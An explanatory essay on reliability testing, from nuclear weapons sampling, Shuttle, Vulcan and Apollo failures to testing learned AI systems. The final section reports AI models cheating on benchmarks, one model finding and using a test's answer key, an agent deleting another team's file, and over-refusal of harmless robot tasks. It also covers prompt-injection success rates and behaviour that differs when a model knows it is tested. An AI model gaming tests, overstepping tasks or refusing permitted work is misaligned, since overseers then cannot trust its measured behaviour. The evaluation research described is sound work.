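Some faults appear only with age, so testing before release cannot find them. To look for such faults, the United States has withdrawn about 11 nuclear weapons of each type from its stockpile each year for examination, including some for flight tests without a nuclear explosion. If 10% of a large stockpile has a defect that the examination would catch, the chance of finding it in one year is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%. Over two years, with 22 weapons, it is 90%.

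The same sample is much less likely to find rarer defects. If only 1% of weapons are affected, two years of sampling would find the defect about 20% of the time, and ten years about 67%. Choosing a sample size therefore means deciding how common a defect may become before sampling should detect it.

Such programmes are easy to neglect because most samples reveal nothing urgent. In 1996 GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, found the Department of Energy behind schedule on flight and laboratory tests. The reasons included unapproved safety studies and suspended work at some facilities. The department had also cut planned tests of the Air Force's intercontinental missiles from three a year to two. If 10% of the missiles had a defect that only a flight would expose, this cut would lower the chance of finding it within two years from 47% to 34%.

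A later GAO report, also titled *Nuclear Weapons*, says that most weapons in the stockpile are older than their designers intended. Faced with a growing backlog of tests, the agency in charge announced in 2007 that it would use models to predict ageing without dismantling weapons. Models can predict the ageing processes that their builders know about, but detecting any other kind of ageing still requires real samples.

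### The Space Shuttle's four test flights

NASA flew the Space Shuttle four times as a test vehicle, each time with two astronauts on board, and declared it operational after the fourth landing on 4 July 1982. Plans in the late 1970s had called for six test flights. Neither number could have come from a reliability target for a crewed vehicle, since four successes show only 84% reliability at 50% confidence, and six show 89%. The flights were meant to verify that the Shuttle could reach orbit, work there, and land safely under real conditions.

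By that standard, the first four Space Shuttle flights went fairly well. The first met all 135 of its objectives, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A brief look at the four Space Shuttle flights*. Fuel-cell trouble cut the second from 124 hours to 54 and forced NASA to drop some objectives, and technicians later found hot-gas damage to a seal in one of its boosters. The third stayed up an extra day because of poor conditions at the landing site. On the fourth, NASA was still measuring how the orbiter responded to heat and cold. Both of that flight's boosters sank before crews could recover them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Past STS achievements*, so engineers could not inspect them.

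Calling the Shuttle operational changed how NASA used it. The fifth flight, four months later, launched two commercial satellites and carried a larger crew, without usable ejection seats. AmericaSpace's *Doing Tab November* (2022) describes the hope that a fleet of four would launch every two weeks, a rate the programme never came close to. Some astronauts did not believe the Shuttle was operational. Bryan O'Connor, who later flew on it, remembered Ken Mattingly, the commander of the fourth flight, telling him that the vehicle would need a hundred flights to become operational.

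The Shuttle eventually lost two crews in 135 flights. A vehicle with that failure rate would complete four flights 94% of the time and 14 flights 81% of the time, so ten more tests would probably have gone well too. Flying only four tests was a smaller mistake than concluding from them that the Shuttle was ready for routine use. Four successes could show that the design worked, but not that it was safe enough for that. Had NASA understood this, it would have kept treating each flight as a test, with a small crew and time to study the hardware before the next launch.

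### A checklist for reducing tests

The person deciding at the gate can use the following checks before agreeing to drop any planned flights.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same configuration | Drawings, build records and software versions match across all the flights counted and the vehicle for release | Count only the flights that match |
| Conditions covered | A list of the winds, temperatures, payloads and trajectories expected in service, with the flight or ground test that covered each | Keep a flight for each condition that nothing else covers |
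| Margins measured | Loads, temperatures and pressures stayed within predictions and well inside the limits, with no trend from flight to flight | Treat the successes as passes only, and keep the planned number |
| Anomalies closed | Engineers have found the cause of each one and shown that the correction works | Wait |
| Monitoring kept | Sensors, data reviews and inspections will continue in service, with a named person who can stop flights | Do not relax |
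| Rule fixed before the results | A dated plan that says what record allows fewer tests and what result restores them | Drop the original reliability claim and report what the completed flights show |

A programme with six successes in 14 planned flights can often cut some of the remaining eight, but not all. Suppose its configuration has not changed and its margins are wide, but all six flights carried light payloads in calm weather. It could keep two test flights, one with the heaviest payload and one in strong winds, and replace the other six with closely monitored flights for customers who accept the risk. But if the programme planned 14 flights because its contract requires 95% reliability at 50% confidence, wide margins do not change the count, and the customer has to agree to a different requirement before the programme can stop early.

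## Deciding what an anomaly, a failure or a design change does to the count

After a nozzle falls off or an engineer changes a valve, someone has to decide whether the run of successful flights has ended and whether the earlier flights still count as evidence. The procedure is to classify the event, find its cause, fix it, show that the fix works, and then decide which earlier tests still apply to the current vehicle. In the cases below, programmes had the most trouble classifying the event and showing that the fix worked.

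### When the mission succeeds and the test fails

NASA's launch policy defines a successful flight as one that met its primary mission requirements. That definition suits a customer, who mainly wants to know whether the satellite arrived. An engineer also wants to know whether the vehicle behaved as predicted, and the two answers can differ. The first five flights of Vulcan, the rocket ULA introduced in 2024, cover every combination of those answers.

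| | Vehicle behaved as predicted | Vehicle did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mission completed | Flight 3 | Flights 2 and 4, which each lost a booster nozzle |
| Mission lost | Flight 1, whose Moon lander failed after the rocket had released it | Flight 5, which lost 40 satellites |

Flights like the second and fourth are the easiest to misread. A rocket carries spare propellant and can swivel its engines to correct its course, so it may reach orbit despite a serious fault. But the next fault of the same kind could be worse, or come at a worse moment. Planners should therefore score each flight twice, once as a mission and once as a test, and use the test score to judge the part that malfunctioned. They should also define a test failure before the flight, because afterwards almost everyone involved has a reason to describe a failure as something less serious.

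Whether an anomaly must delay the next flight depends partly on what that flight must do. On the first Ariane 6 flight, in July 2024, an auxiliary propulsion unit failed to start because a temperature reading was out of limits. The upper stage could not make its final burn and stayed in orbit with two re-entry capsules still attached. According to The Space Review's *Gaining confidence in new launch vehicles*, investigators noted that the second mission could deliver its satellite without that burn. The launch company still corrected the software so it could bring the second upper stage down. Flying with a known fault can be reasonable if engineers understand it well enough to say what else it might affect.

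An anomaly also gives reason to doubt the tests and models that failed to predict it. The Orion capsule returned safely from NASA's uncrewed Artemis 1 mission in 2022, but its heat shield had eroded in an unexpected way. Ground tests had not predicted this, which NASA's Amit Kshatriya, quoted in The Space Review, blamed on an accumulation of small errors. After such a surprise, a programme should recheck anything else it approved based on the same tests.

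### Finding the cause and proving the fix

The Space Review's *CSI* divides a failure review into an investigation, which finds the root cause, and a recovery, which corrects it. A good explanation has to account for the earlier successes as well as the failure. If cold made a seal fail, for example, then the earlier successful flights should have been warmer, or something else should have protected the seal.

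The next difficulty is showing that the correction made a difference. If the old design failed one test in ten, a single clean test of the new design is weak evidence, because the old one would have passed it 90% of the time. If the team wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting a fix that did nothing, it needs 29 clean tests when the old design failed one time in ten, 11 when it failed one time in four, five when it failed half the time, and two when it failed nine times in ten.

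Engineers therefore try to devise a ground test that makes the old part fail almost every time. Reproducing the failure can confirm its cause, and a few passes by the new part are then strong evidence that the fix works.

When the cause is a manufacturing fault, the programme has to show that its inspectors can now catch a bad part, perhaps by giving them samples with known defects. Firing a well-made part isn't enough, because it shows only that well-made parts work. The programme must also check the units already in storage for the same fault.

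### Why deleting a fixed failure overstates reliability

Suppose a vehicle fails on its fourth flight, engineers change one part, and the next six flights succeed. The team could report that record in several ways.

| Way of counting | Record | Reliability shown at 50% confidence | At 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the failure | 9 successes in 9 flights | 93% | 77% |
| Count only flights since the fix | 6 in 6 | 89% | 68% |
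| Keep every flight | 9 in 10 | 84% | 66% |

Deleting the failure gives the most favorable figure because it assumes that the fix works perfectly and introduced no new fault. It also counts three flights made with the old part as if they had tested the new one. Keeping every flight can be too harsh, since it counts a failure against the current vehicle even though the fault may be gone. The six flights since the change are the safest basis for a claim about the current vehicle. The earlier flights are still useful evidence about parts that the change didn't affect.

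Reliability engineers use the term "fix effectiveness factor" for the share of a failure mode's rate that a correction removes. If a fault strikes one flight in ten and the fix removes 70% of the risk, three flights in a hundred will still fail that way, which alone is enough to break a 98% reliability requirement. Anyone who deletes the failure from the count is assuming a factor of 100%. That may be nearly right if the new part has repeatedly passed a test that the old one almost always failed, but it is a guess if the team has only changed a drawing and not tested the new part.

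NASA does not always restart the count after a launch failure. A certified rocket keeps its certification if a NASA engineering review board agrees with the identified cause and the corrective action. To keep low-risk status, the launch company must let NASA take part in the failure review. If a rocket is still accumulating consecutive successes, a failure does not automatically break the run when NASA's engineers judge that the part responsible already has enough flight history.

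The rule makes sense because a rocket with 100 flights and one well-understood failure is a better risk than one with 14 flights and none, and because a company that would lose its certification after any failure would have a strong incentive to play anomalies down. But the rule depends on the board judging the cause correctly. It doesn't require a set number of successful flights or firings with the fix, so a plausible but wrong diagnosis could pass.

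### Vulcan's first nozzle loss

Vulcan needed two flights for certification to carry US national security satellites. After the first, in January 2024, ULA's chief executive, Tory Bruno, called it the cleanest first launch of his career and said he was "supremely confident" about the second. One clean flight could not justify much confidence, because a fault that appears on one flight in ten has a 90% chance of not appearing on a single flight. The chance is 81% for two flights and still 23% for 14.

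The second flight, on 4 October 2024, carried a dummy payload because the planned spacecraft was not ready. ULA paid for the launch, and Bruno put the cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. About 35 seconds after liftoff, one of the two solid-fuel boosters lost its nozzle. The booster kept burning, and SpaceNews reported that it lost less than 2% of its expected total push. The main engines steered against the uneven thrust, the first stage made up the shortfall from its reserves, and the rocket reached its orbit very accurately. ULA called the event an "observation", and Bruno judged the mission one of the company's most successful.

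Bruno also pointed out that nothing similar had happened in 35 firings of the GEM 63, a smaller motor by the same maker, Northrop Grumman. Only a few firings had involved the larger GEM 63XL that Vulcan uses, so most of the heritage evidence came from motors with a different nozzle.

Investigators examined pieces of the lost nozzle and found that an insulator inside it had failed to protect the metal structure from the exhaust. They traced the failure to a manufacturing defect. Northrop Grumman then fired a full-size motor in Utah in February 2025. According to Spaceflight Now's *U.S. Space Force certifies ULA's Vulcan rocket*, Bruno said the firing had confirmed the corrective actions.

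The Space Force certified Vulcan the following month. *US Space Force certifies United Launch Alliance Vulcan* (U.S. Space Force, 2025) lists 52 criteria covering more than 180 tasks, including 18 reviews of subsystem design and testing and 114 hardware and software audits. The flight that lost a nozzle counted as one of the two required demonstrations. This was consistent with a mission-based definition of success, because the payload reached its intended destination.

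The successful Utah firing was weak statistical evidence that the fix worked. One of the first four boosters to fly had lost its nozzle. If that was the true failure rate and the fix did nothing, the firing would still have had a three-in-four chance of succeeding. The case for certification therefore depended on the diagnosis being right.

### The second nozzle loss and the redesign

Vulcan's third flight, in August 2025, went as planned. Briefly's *ULA aimed to launch up to 10 Vulcan rockets this year* describes how ULA decided to recover the spent booster casings from the Atlantic and check them for signs of near-failure, even though telemetry from all four boosters had been "spot-on". This was a sensible precaution. If the fix had done nothing and each booster had a one-in-four chance of failing, five clean boosters in a row, counting the one in Utah, would still occur about 24% of the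 time. With a one-in-ten chance of failure, they would occur 59% of the time.

The Space Review's *Reforging Vulcan* (2026) quotes ULA's acting chief executive, John Elbon, telling reporters on 10 February 2026 that the rocket's anomalies were "behind us now". Two days later, the fourth flight had another nozzle failure on one of its four boosters. The rocket rolled more than intended, and the main engines again corrected the problem. Both military satellites reached their orbit.

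This time the customer did not count the flight as a successful test, even though the mission succeeded. Later that month, Colonel Eric Zarybnisky of the Space Force said Vulcan would launch no more of the service's missions until ULA had solved the anomaly (Dinner, 2026, *US Space Force pauses national security launches on ULA Vulcan rocket*). In October the service moved six launches to SpaceX, including one with a missile-warning satellite (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX*).

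The second investigation had less evidence because the debris had probably sunk in water too deep for recovery. Northrop Grumman test-fired a motor with an improved nozzle on 15 April, but it had begun improving the nozzle before the February failure. ULA's Gary Wentz told Aviation Week in March that whether the new nozzle would fly depended on the test and the root cause.

In late October, ULA announced that it was ready to fly. Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026) quotes a company statement that the team had identified "several potential contributors" and addressed them by changing the nozzle's design and manufacture. ULA did not name a single root cause, and it said testing and analysis would continue alongside the mission. The design change suggests that the investigators no longer blamed workmanship alone, although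 ULA has not said whether both nozzles failed for the same reason.

A stronger nozzle can be a good remedy even when the cause is uncertain, because added margin may protect against several possible causes. But a team that doesn't know the cause will struggle to build a test that the old nozzle reliably fails, so it has to learn from flights whether the new one is better. ULA made this argument publicly, saying that the flight would provide valuable data to validate the improvements, and it flew with 40 of Amazon's internet satellites on board.

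### The loss of the fifth flight

The launch on 15 November 2026 tested several other changes along with the nozzle. It was the first Vulcan flight with six boosters and the first with the version of the Centaur upper stage that ULA had adapted for low orbits. Blue Origin, which makes the first-stage engines, had also upgraded the engines' oxygen valve after its own New Glenn rocket exploded in May.

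The boosters appeared to work normally, but the first stage began to produce too little thrust just after liftoff. ULA's *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026) explains that the stages separated at too low an altitude and speed to reach orbit. The upper stage started properly but could not make up the difference, and controllers lost contact about ten minutes into the flight. Smith's *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (2026) describes the flight as the first total failure in ULA's 20-year history.

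On 18 November ULA said that the first-stage engines had received too little fuel from the rocket, and that the data did not indicate a problem with the engines themselves. Wall (2026) reported in *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'* that the root cause was still under investigation. According to UA.News' *ULA links Vulcan rocket failure to fuel supply*, the preliminary findings also rule out the upgraded oxygen valve as the cause. The FAA is overseeing the investigation and must approve ULA's final report.

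The mission failed, but it was a successful first test of the new nozzle. Six boosters without a nozzle loss are encouraging but weak evidence. Two of the 12 boosters on the first four flights lost their nozzles, and at that rate six in a row would keep theirs about a third of the time even if the new design were no better.

The earlier flights are harder to interpret as evidence about the fuel supply. If the fault was present from the beginning and appears on one flight in ten, it had a 66% chance of not appearing on any of the first four. If it arose from something new on the fifth flight, the first four didn't test for it. Until investigators know which is true, ULA can't use the earlier successes to argue that the fuel system is sound.

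If the Space Force had restarted the count after the first nozzle loss and required two clean flights with the corrected boosters, the fourth flight would have failed that requirement and Vulcan would have remained uncertified. But both military missions that flew after certification delivered their satellites, so the stricter rule would have delayed them without preventing a loss. It would not have protected Amazon either, because Amazon did not need the Space Force's approval to launch. The February pause, prompted by an anomaly on a successful mission, kept military satellites off the fifth flight.

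### From Apollo 6 to a crew on the next Saturn V

NASA faced a similar decision in 1968, with people's lives at stake. On Apollo 6, the second uncrewed flight of the Saturn V, the first stage vibrated lengthwise for about half a minute, more strongly than NASA would accept for a crew. Two of the second stage's five engines then shut down early, and the third stage's engine failed to restart in orbit. A piece of the panelling around the payload also came off. NASA nevertheless used the next Saturn V to send three astronauts around the Moon on Apollo 8 that December.

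Engineers traced the engine trouble to a thin fuel line with a flexible section. On the test stand, air and moisture condensed on the cold line and damped its vibration. In the vacuum of space, nothing could condense on the line, so it shook until it broke. Such lines also broke when engineers ran them in a vacuum chamber. The team replaced the flexible section with bends in a solid pipe. It also found that the second engine to stop was healthy and had shut down because crossed wires sent it a command meant for the engine next to it.

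The vibration came from a feedback loop in which pulses in thrust shook the propellant lines, and the disturbed flow caused more pulses. Engineers put pockets of helium in the first stage's liquid-oxygen lines to act as shock absorbers, and tested the change in ground firings.

NASA's flight record alone gave it almost no case for carrying a crew. It had flown two Saturn Vs, one of them with serious faults, and had never flown the helium system. Its case depended on ground tests that had reproduced the fuel line failure and shown why earlier tests missed it. The crew also had an escape system for much of the ascent.

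The corrections worked but did not remove every fault of the same type. On Apollo 8 the second stage vibrated late in its burn, and in 1970 a stronger vibration shut down the centre engine of Apollo 13's second stage about two minutes early. NASA had fixed the stage that caused trouble on Apollo 6. It might have started work on the second stage sooner if it had asked where else the same mechanism could occur.

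### O-ring erosion before Challenger

The Space Shuttle's boosters were built in segments, and each joint relied on a pair of rubber O-rings to hold in the hot gas. The design allowed for no erosion of these rings, but technicians found some after the second flight, in November 1981, and rings in these joints were damaged on seven of the first 24 flights. All 24 missions returned safely. Counted by mission, the Shuttle had shown 97% reliability at 50% confidence, even though its booster joints had repeatedly failed to perform as designed.

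Managers and engineers gradually accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. Tests suggested that a ring could lose about three times as much material as any had lost in flight and still seal, and the managers and engineers called this a safety margin. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant there was no safety margin. In 1985, after hot gas burned through the first ring in a nozzle joint, NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived the constraint for each flight that followed.

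The evening before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at the booster's maker warned that cold would stiffen the O-rings sealing its joints, but their managers overruled them. They had discussed mainly the earlier flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. Including the flights without damage would have made the link between cold and damage much clearer. The commission that investigated the accident found damage on only four of 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, but on every launch below that temperature. Challenger lifted off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any previous Shuttle launch. A booster joint leaked, and all seven astronauts died.

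After Apollo 6, engineers held to their original predictions, reproduced the main engine failure and changed the hardware before anyone flew. The Shuttle programme revised its standard for acceptable damage to match what it found after each flight, and kept launching while engineers worked on a better joint. Each safe landing then seemed to support the new standard. Schedule pressure does not explain the difference between the two decisions, because Apollo's deadline was at least as firm.

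ULA's handling of the nozzle falls between the two. The company grounded Vulcan for nine months and redesigned the part, but returned to flight without naming a root cause.

### When a change restarts the count

Each earlier test is evidence about particular hardware and software under particular conditions. After a design change, the count should restart for whatever the change could affect and continue for the rest.

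| Change | Effect on the count | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New core stage or main engine | Restarts wholly | Qualification and the planned flight sequence |
| Redesign of a part whose failure could lose the vehicle | Restarts for that part and for anything whose loads, heat or flow it alters | The test that made the old part fail, qualification, then a flight with a cheap payload |
| Corrected manufacturing step, same design | Restarts for workmanship only | A check that inspectors catch the defect, and inspection of stored units |
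| Same vehicle in new conditions, such as colder weather or more boosters | Old flights count only for the old conditions | Analysis and ground tests, then a closely monitored flight |
| New flight-control code | Restarts for the software and for any hardware it drives differently | Every simulated flight and the end-to-end test, using the final version |
| New mission values in unchanged code | No restart if they stay within the tested range | A simulated flight with the exact values loaded |
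| Identical replacement part | No restart | Acceptance tests |
| No change, but a failure with an unknown cause | Restarts for every system that could have caused it | Tests that could tell the possible causes apart |

Under NASA's launch policy, a major upgrade to a certified rocket may require further review or a demonstration flight, but not necessarily complete recertification. Strap-on boosters don't count toward what makes a configuration new under the policy, so the two extra boosters on Vulcan's fifth flight would not have made it a new configuration, although they changed the loads and acceleration of the whole rocket.

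Software changes need wider retesting than their size suggests. A new bracket mostly affects the parts around it, but a changed line of code can affect anything that shares its data or its computer. Changing a single number can also cause a failure. In April 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered −0.1992476 for a steering constant that should have been −1.992476. The code was unchanged, and a simulated flight with the actual values could have exposed the mistake.

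Several modifications may each be too minor to restart the test count, but together produce a vehicle that differs considerably from those that flew the counted tests. Reviewers should therefore compare the vehicle awaiting release with those vehicles as well as with its immediate predecessor.

After a partial restart, the newest critical part limits the reliability the programme can claim. Suppose a rocket has flown 12 times without failure, but only the last two flights used a redesigned fuel valve. Those two flights demonstrate 71% reliability for the valve at 50% confidence, regardless of the ten earlier successes. The programme can improve on that figure without another ten launches by running the valve hundreds of times on a bench, at flight pressure and temperature, and saving the remaining flights for conditions the bench can't reproduce.

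## Checking whether the method fits a learned system

A valve that opens hundreds of times on a bench gives good evidence about other valves of the same design, because those valves will meet much the same pressures in flight and valves don't behave differently under test. Test counts rely on several assumptions of this kind. Ordinary software already violates some of them, and a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than rules written by engineers, violates more of them than hardware does.

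### What ordinary software already changed

Software does not wear out, and copying it introduces no manufacturing defects, so its failures come from design faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such faults are hard to rule out by testing. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, so engineers can test a structure above its expected load and trust it at lower loads. Software lacks this continuity. A program may handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of a measurable stress.

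A long run without failure is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. For a target of a billion hours, even those odds would require about a billion hours of failure-free running, which is much the same barrier that Butler and Finelli found.

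Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping critical software simple, changing it little between versions, and adding a safety monitor that is as independent as possible. They also suggest designing the surrounding system so that it does not depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

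Learned systems have the same problems, but engineers lose one of the main remedies, which is reading the design. After Ariane 5 broke up, investigators could point to an unprotected number conversion in the guidance code. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and engineers cannot yet find a fault by reading through them.

### The assumptions behind a test count

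| Assumption | Hardware | Ordinary software | Learned system | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures vary from unit to unit | True of bad workmanship, false of design errors | False | False | Count different situations, not copies |
| Tests are independent | Roughly true if batches and conditions vary | Doubtful for similar inputs | Doubtful, especially for repeats of one scene | Count scenarios, and vary each one |
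| Test conditions match use | Engineers measure the loads and add margin | True if testers know the mix of inputs | Hard to achieve, since almost any text or picture may arrive | Test in the form the system will have in use |
| The configuration is fixed | Drawings and build records define it | Version records define it | Instructions, tools and training all count | Record everything, and retest after changes |
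| Nobody searches for the failing input | True except in combat or sabotage | False if attackers can reach it | False, and ordinary language may be enough | Let testers search too |
| The system does not respond to being tested | True | True unless programmers write such a response | Sometimes false | Compare behaviour in tests and in use |

### A thousand copies of one specimen

Each extra rocket gives testers another chance to find a bad weld. Copies of a trained model are identical, so a thousand copies that each answer a different question provide the same evidence as one copy that answers all the questions in turn, only faster. If they all answer the same question, the test measures only the randomness in the model's choice of words.

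A fault shared by every copy of a model can do more damage in service than a fault in a single unit, such as a bad weld that destroys one rocket. An input that makes one copy fail can make every copy in use fail on the same day.

Having a second model check the first is only a partial remedy, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs, as separately written programs do. Results in *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) fit this pattern. SayDo is a set of 11 test tasks in which a robot receives a harmless instruction in a scene that contains a hazard. In one task, the robot is told to light a candle just below a curtain. When six models from five developers were shown a picture of the scene, they chose to light the candle in 57 of 60 runs. In another task, the hazard was that the robot could pour bleach into acid waste, and none of the models made that mistake in 60 runs with a picture.

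The curtain's height is hard to judge from a photograph, so another model looking at the same photograph may well miss the danger too. Alt suggests monitoring the robot's commands, for instance by checking each pour against the laboratory's records. A simple program could do that without sharing the models' weaknesses.

### Repeated runs and changes of wording

Alt ran each model ten times on each task in each setting. The objects never moved, so the ten runs differed only in the model's random choices. The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash show how little such repeats can reveal. The model declined to light the candle in all 20 runs of two written versions of the candle task. By the success-run formula, those results would demonstrate 89% reliability at 90% confidence. But when the same model controlled a simulated robot arm, it lit the candle in all ten runs.

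For this reason, Alt bases the statistics on tasks instead of runs. If a model passed all 110 runs in one setting, counting runs would give 98% reliability at 90% confidence, while counting the 11 tasks would give 81%. Even the lower figure holds only if the tasks are a fair sample of a robot's work, and Alt chose them because each one contains a hazard.

Small changes in wording can also change the result. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* describes four scenarios in which a model can earn a high score without doing the task. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated to varying degrees, and how much they cheated depended heavily on the prompt. In SayDo's mug task, the mug is only a photograph on a monitor, and grasping it would damage the screen. When models read a written log that described the mug as "on the screen", they tried to pick it up in 50 of 60 runs, compared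 with 30 of 60 when they saw camera pictures.

Testers should write several versions of each scenario, changing the wording, the objects and the order of events. They learn more from ten versions of one scenario than from ten identical runs, but less than from ten different scenarios.

### Whether a chat test predicts robot control

Hardware programmes begin with bench tests because a part that fails on the bench will probably fail in flight too. For a model that will control a robot, the equivalent that takes the least effort is to ask it questions in a chat. SayDo checks how well that works by presenting each task in six settings, ranging from a written question about an imagined robot, through pictures and written plans, to controlling a simulated arm one command at a time. The information that reveals the hazard is available in all six.

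Averaged across the six models, the share of hazardous runs that ended in the unsafe action rose from 14% in the first chat setting to 47% in the simulator, but results differed sharply between models.

| Model | Unsafe when asked about an imagined robot | Unsafe when controlling the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
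| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 23% |

A gate that required an unsafe rate below 5% in chat would have passed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and stopped Claude Fable 5.2, which was far safer in the simulator. The first three models are open-weight (anyone can download them), and all three became much less safe in the simulator. The three closed models showed no measurable change as a group. Chat results were a good guide to simulator safety for half the models, but they could not be used to identify which models those were.

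In 73% of unsafe runs, the model flagged the hazard but acted anyway. Alt tentatively attributes this to safety training that covers conversations far better than robot control. If so, a model could pass the chat stage because of that training, without the developer learning much about how the robot would behave.

Results were somewhat closer to the simulator's when models controlled the robot step by step but read text instead of seeing camera pictures, with an unsafe rate of 38% against 47% in the simulator. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with an unsafe rate of 48% in that setting, was still much safer there than in the simulator. A cheap stage is useful for finding problems early, and Qwen's 42% in chat would have been reason enough to stop and investigate. Even after a clean result at that stage, a model still has to be tested in the form in which it will be used.

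The simulator figures do not show how often such robots would cause harm in a real kitchen. Alt designed the hazardous tasks so that refusing was the only safe response, and simulated liquids and fabrics differ from real ones. When a scene offered a safe way to do the job, the unsafe rate under step-by-step control fell from 40% to 25%.

A gate that counted only unsafe actions would also pass a model that refuses everything. Under step-by-step control, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% of harmless tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra left 28%. Such failures resemble the producer's risk in hardware testing, and a gate needs a limit on them as well.

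### Configurations and the record of earlier models

A learned system's configuration includes the trained model, its standing instructions, its tools and the software that connects them. Changing only the instructions can change the system's behavior. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety said that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes curb cheating. Changing the connecting software may have less effect. Alt ran an earlier version of SayDo with two different programs connecting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to the simulator, and counted 35 unsafe runs with one and 38 with the other.

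After replacing a valve, engineers can restart the test count for that part alone. After retraining, they should rerun the whole set of tests, because retraining can alter the parameters behind every behaviour at once.

Developers may want credit for the good record of their earlier models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, offers a way to check whether they deserve it. One of its tests measures how often a model cheats while working as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in several steps. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

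Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, but its Gemini 4 Neon did so in only 8.0%, so the first model's rate would have been a very poor estimate of the second's. Knowing the developer still helps somewhat, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates among the 20 tested. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%.

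In July, CyberScoop reported that research by the UK's AI Security Institute had found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat. The researchers thought training techniques were responsible. If they are right, a developer's good record is useful evidence only while it keeps the same training methods. Even then, the evidence builds slowly, since five successful products give the sixth only a 6/7 chance of success under a uniform prior. That figure also assumes the sixth product resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

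Results from one cheating test may not carry over to another, either. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test, and the next-best model scored 39%. Gray Swan's test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences between scores also deserve caution. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. Testers can use an earlier model's failures to decide where to look first, but a good result from that model is a poor reason to skip a test that costs so little to run.

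### When people choose the inputs

People search for inputs that make a model fail, whereas the wind on a rocket isn't aimed at its weakest joint. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Gray Swan measures how often at least one of up to 15 such attacks succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

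Even the lowest rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If attacks were independent, a 2.3% chance of success within 15 attempts would mean about one success in 650 attempts, and someone who tried 1,000 times would have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and an attack that works on one copy of a system will probably work on the others. For systems open to attack, an estimate of how much effort a successful attack takes is therefore more useful than a failure rate on typical inputs. Testers can estimate that effort by attacking the system themselves, and operators can increase it by limiting attempts and watching for suspicious ones.

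Ordinary users can cause a model to fail without meaning any harm. Whenever a model declined a hazardous task in SayDo, a scripted operator first reassured it, then claimed authority, and finally stressed the consequences of delay. None of these messages added information about the hazard. Models complied in 10% of such runs in chat and 22% under step-by-step control, usually after the first message, although the two GPT models never did in 1,131 runs. A test that ended at the first refusal would have missed 41% of SayDo's unsafe runs.

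### When a model recognises the test

A learned system can develop different behavior under test without anyone intending it. Ordinary software behaves differently under test only if someone writes it to do so. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software for its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during the tests.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic published in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model inferred from the questions' unusually specific form that they came from a test. It then identified the test, found the answer key and used it.

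To measure how much a model's behaviour depends on being tested, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving it the same tasks in test-like contexts and in contexts that resemble ordinary use. Testers score both the same way and subtract the ordinary-use rate from the test rate. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average over both contexts cannot reveal this difference. For example, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use has the same average, 50%, as one that behaves well half the time in both.

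The difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use can be large enough to reverse a decision at a gate. In one hypothetical example, a model acts deceptively in 5% of tests, and the limit for use is 10%. If the test context lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%.

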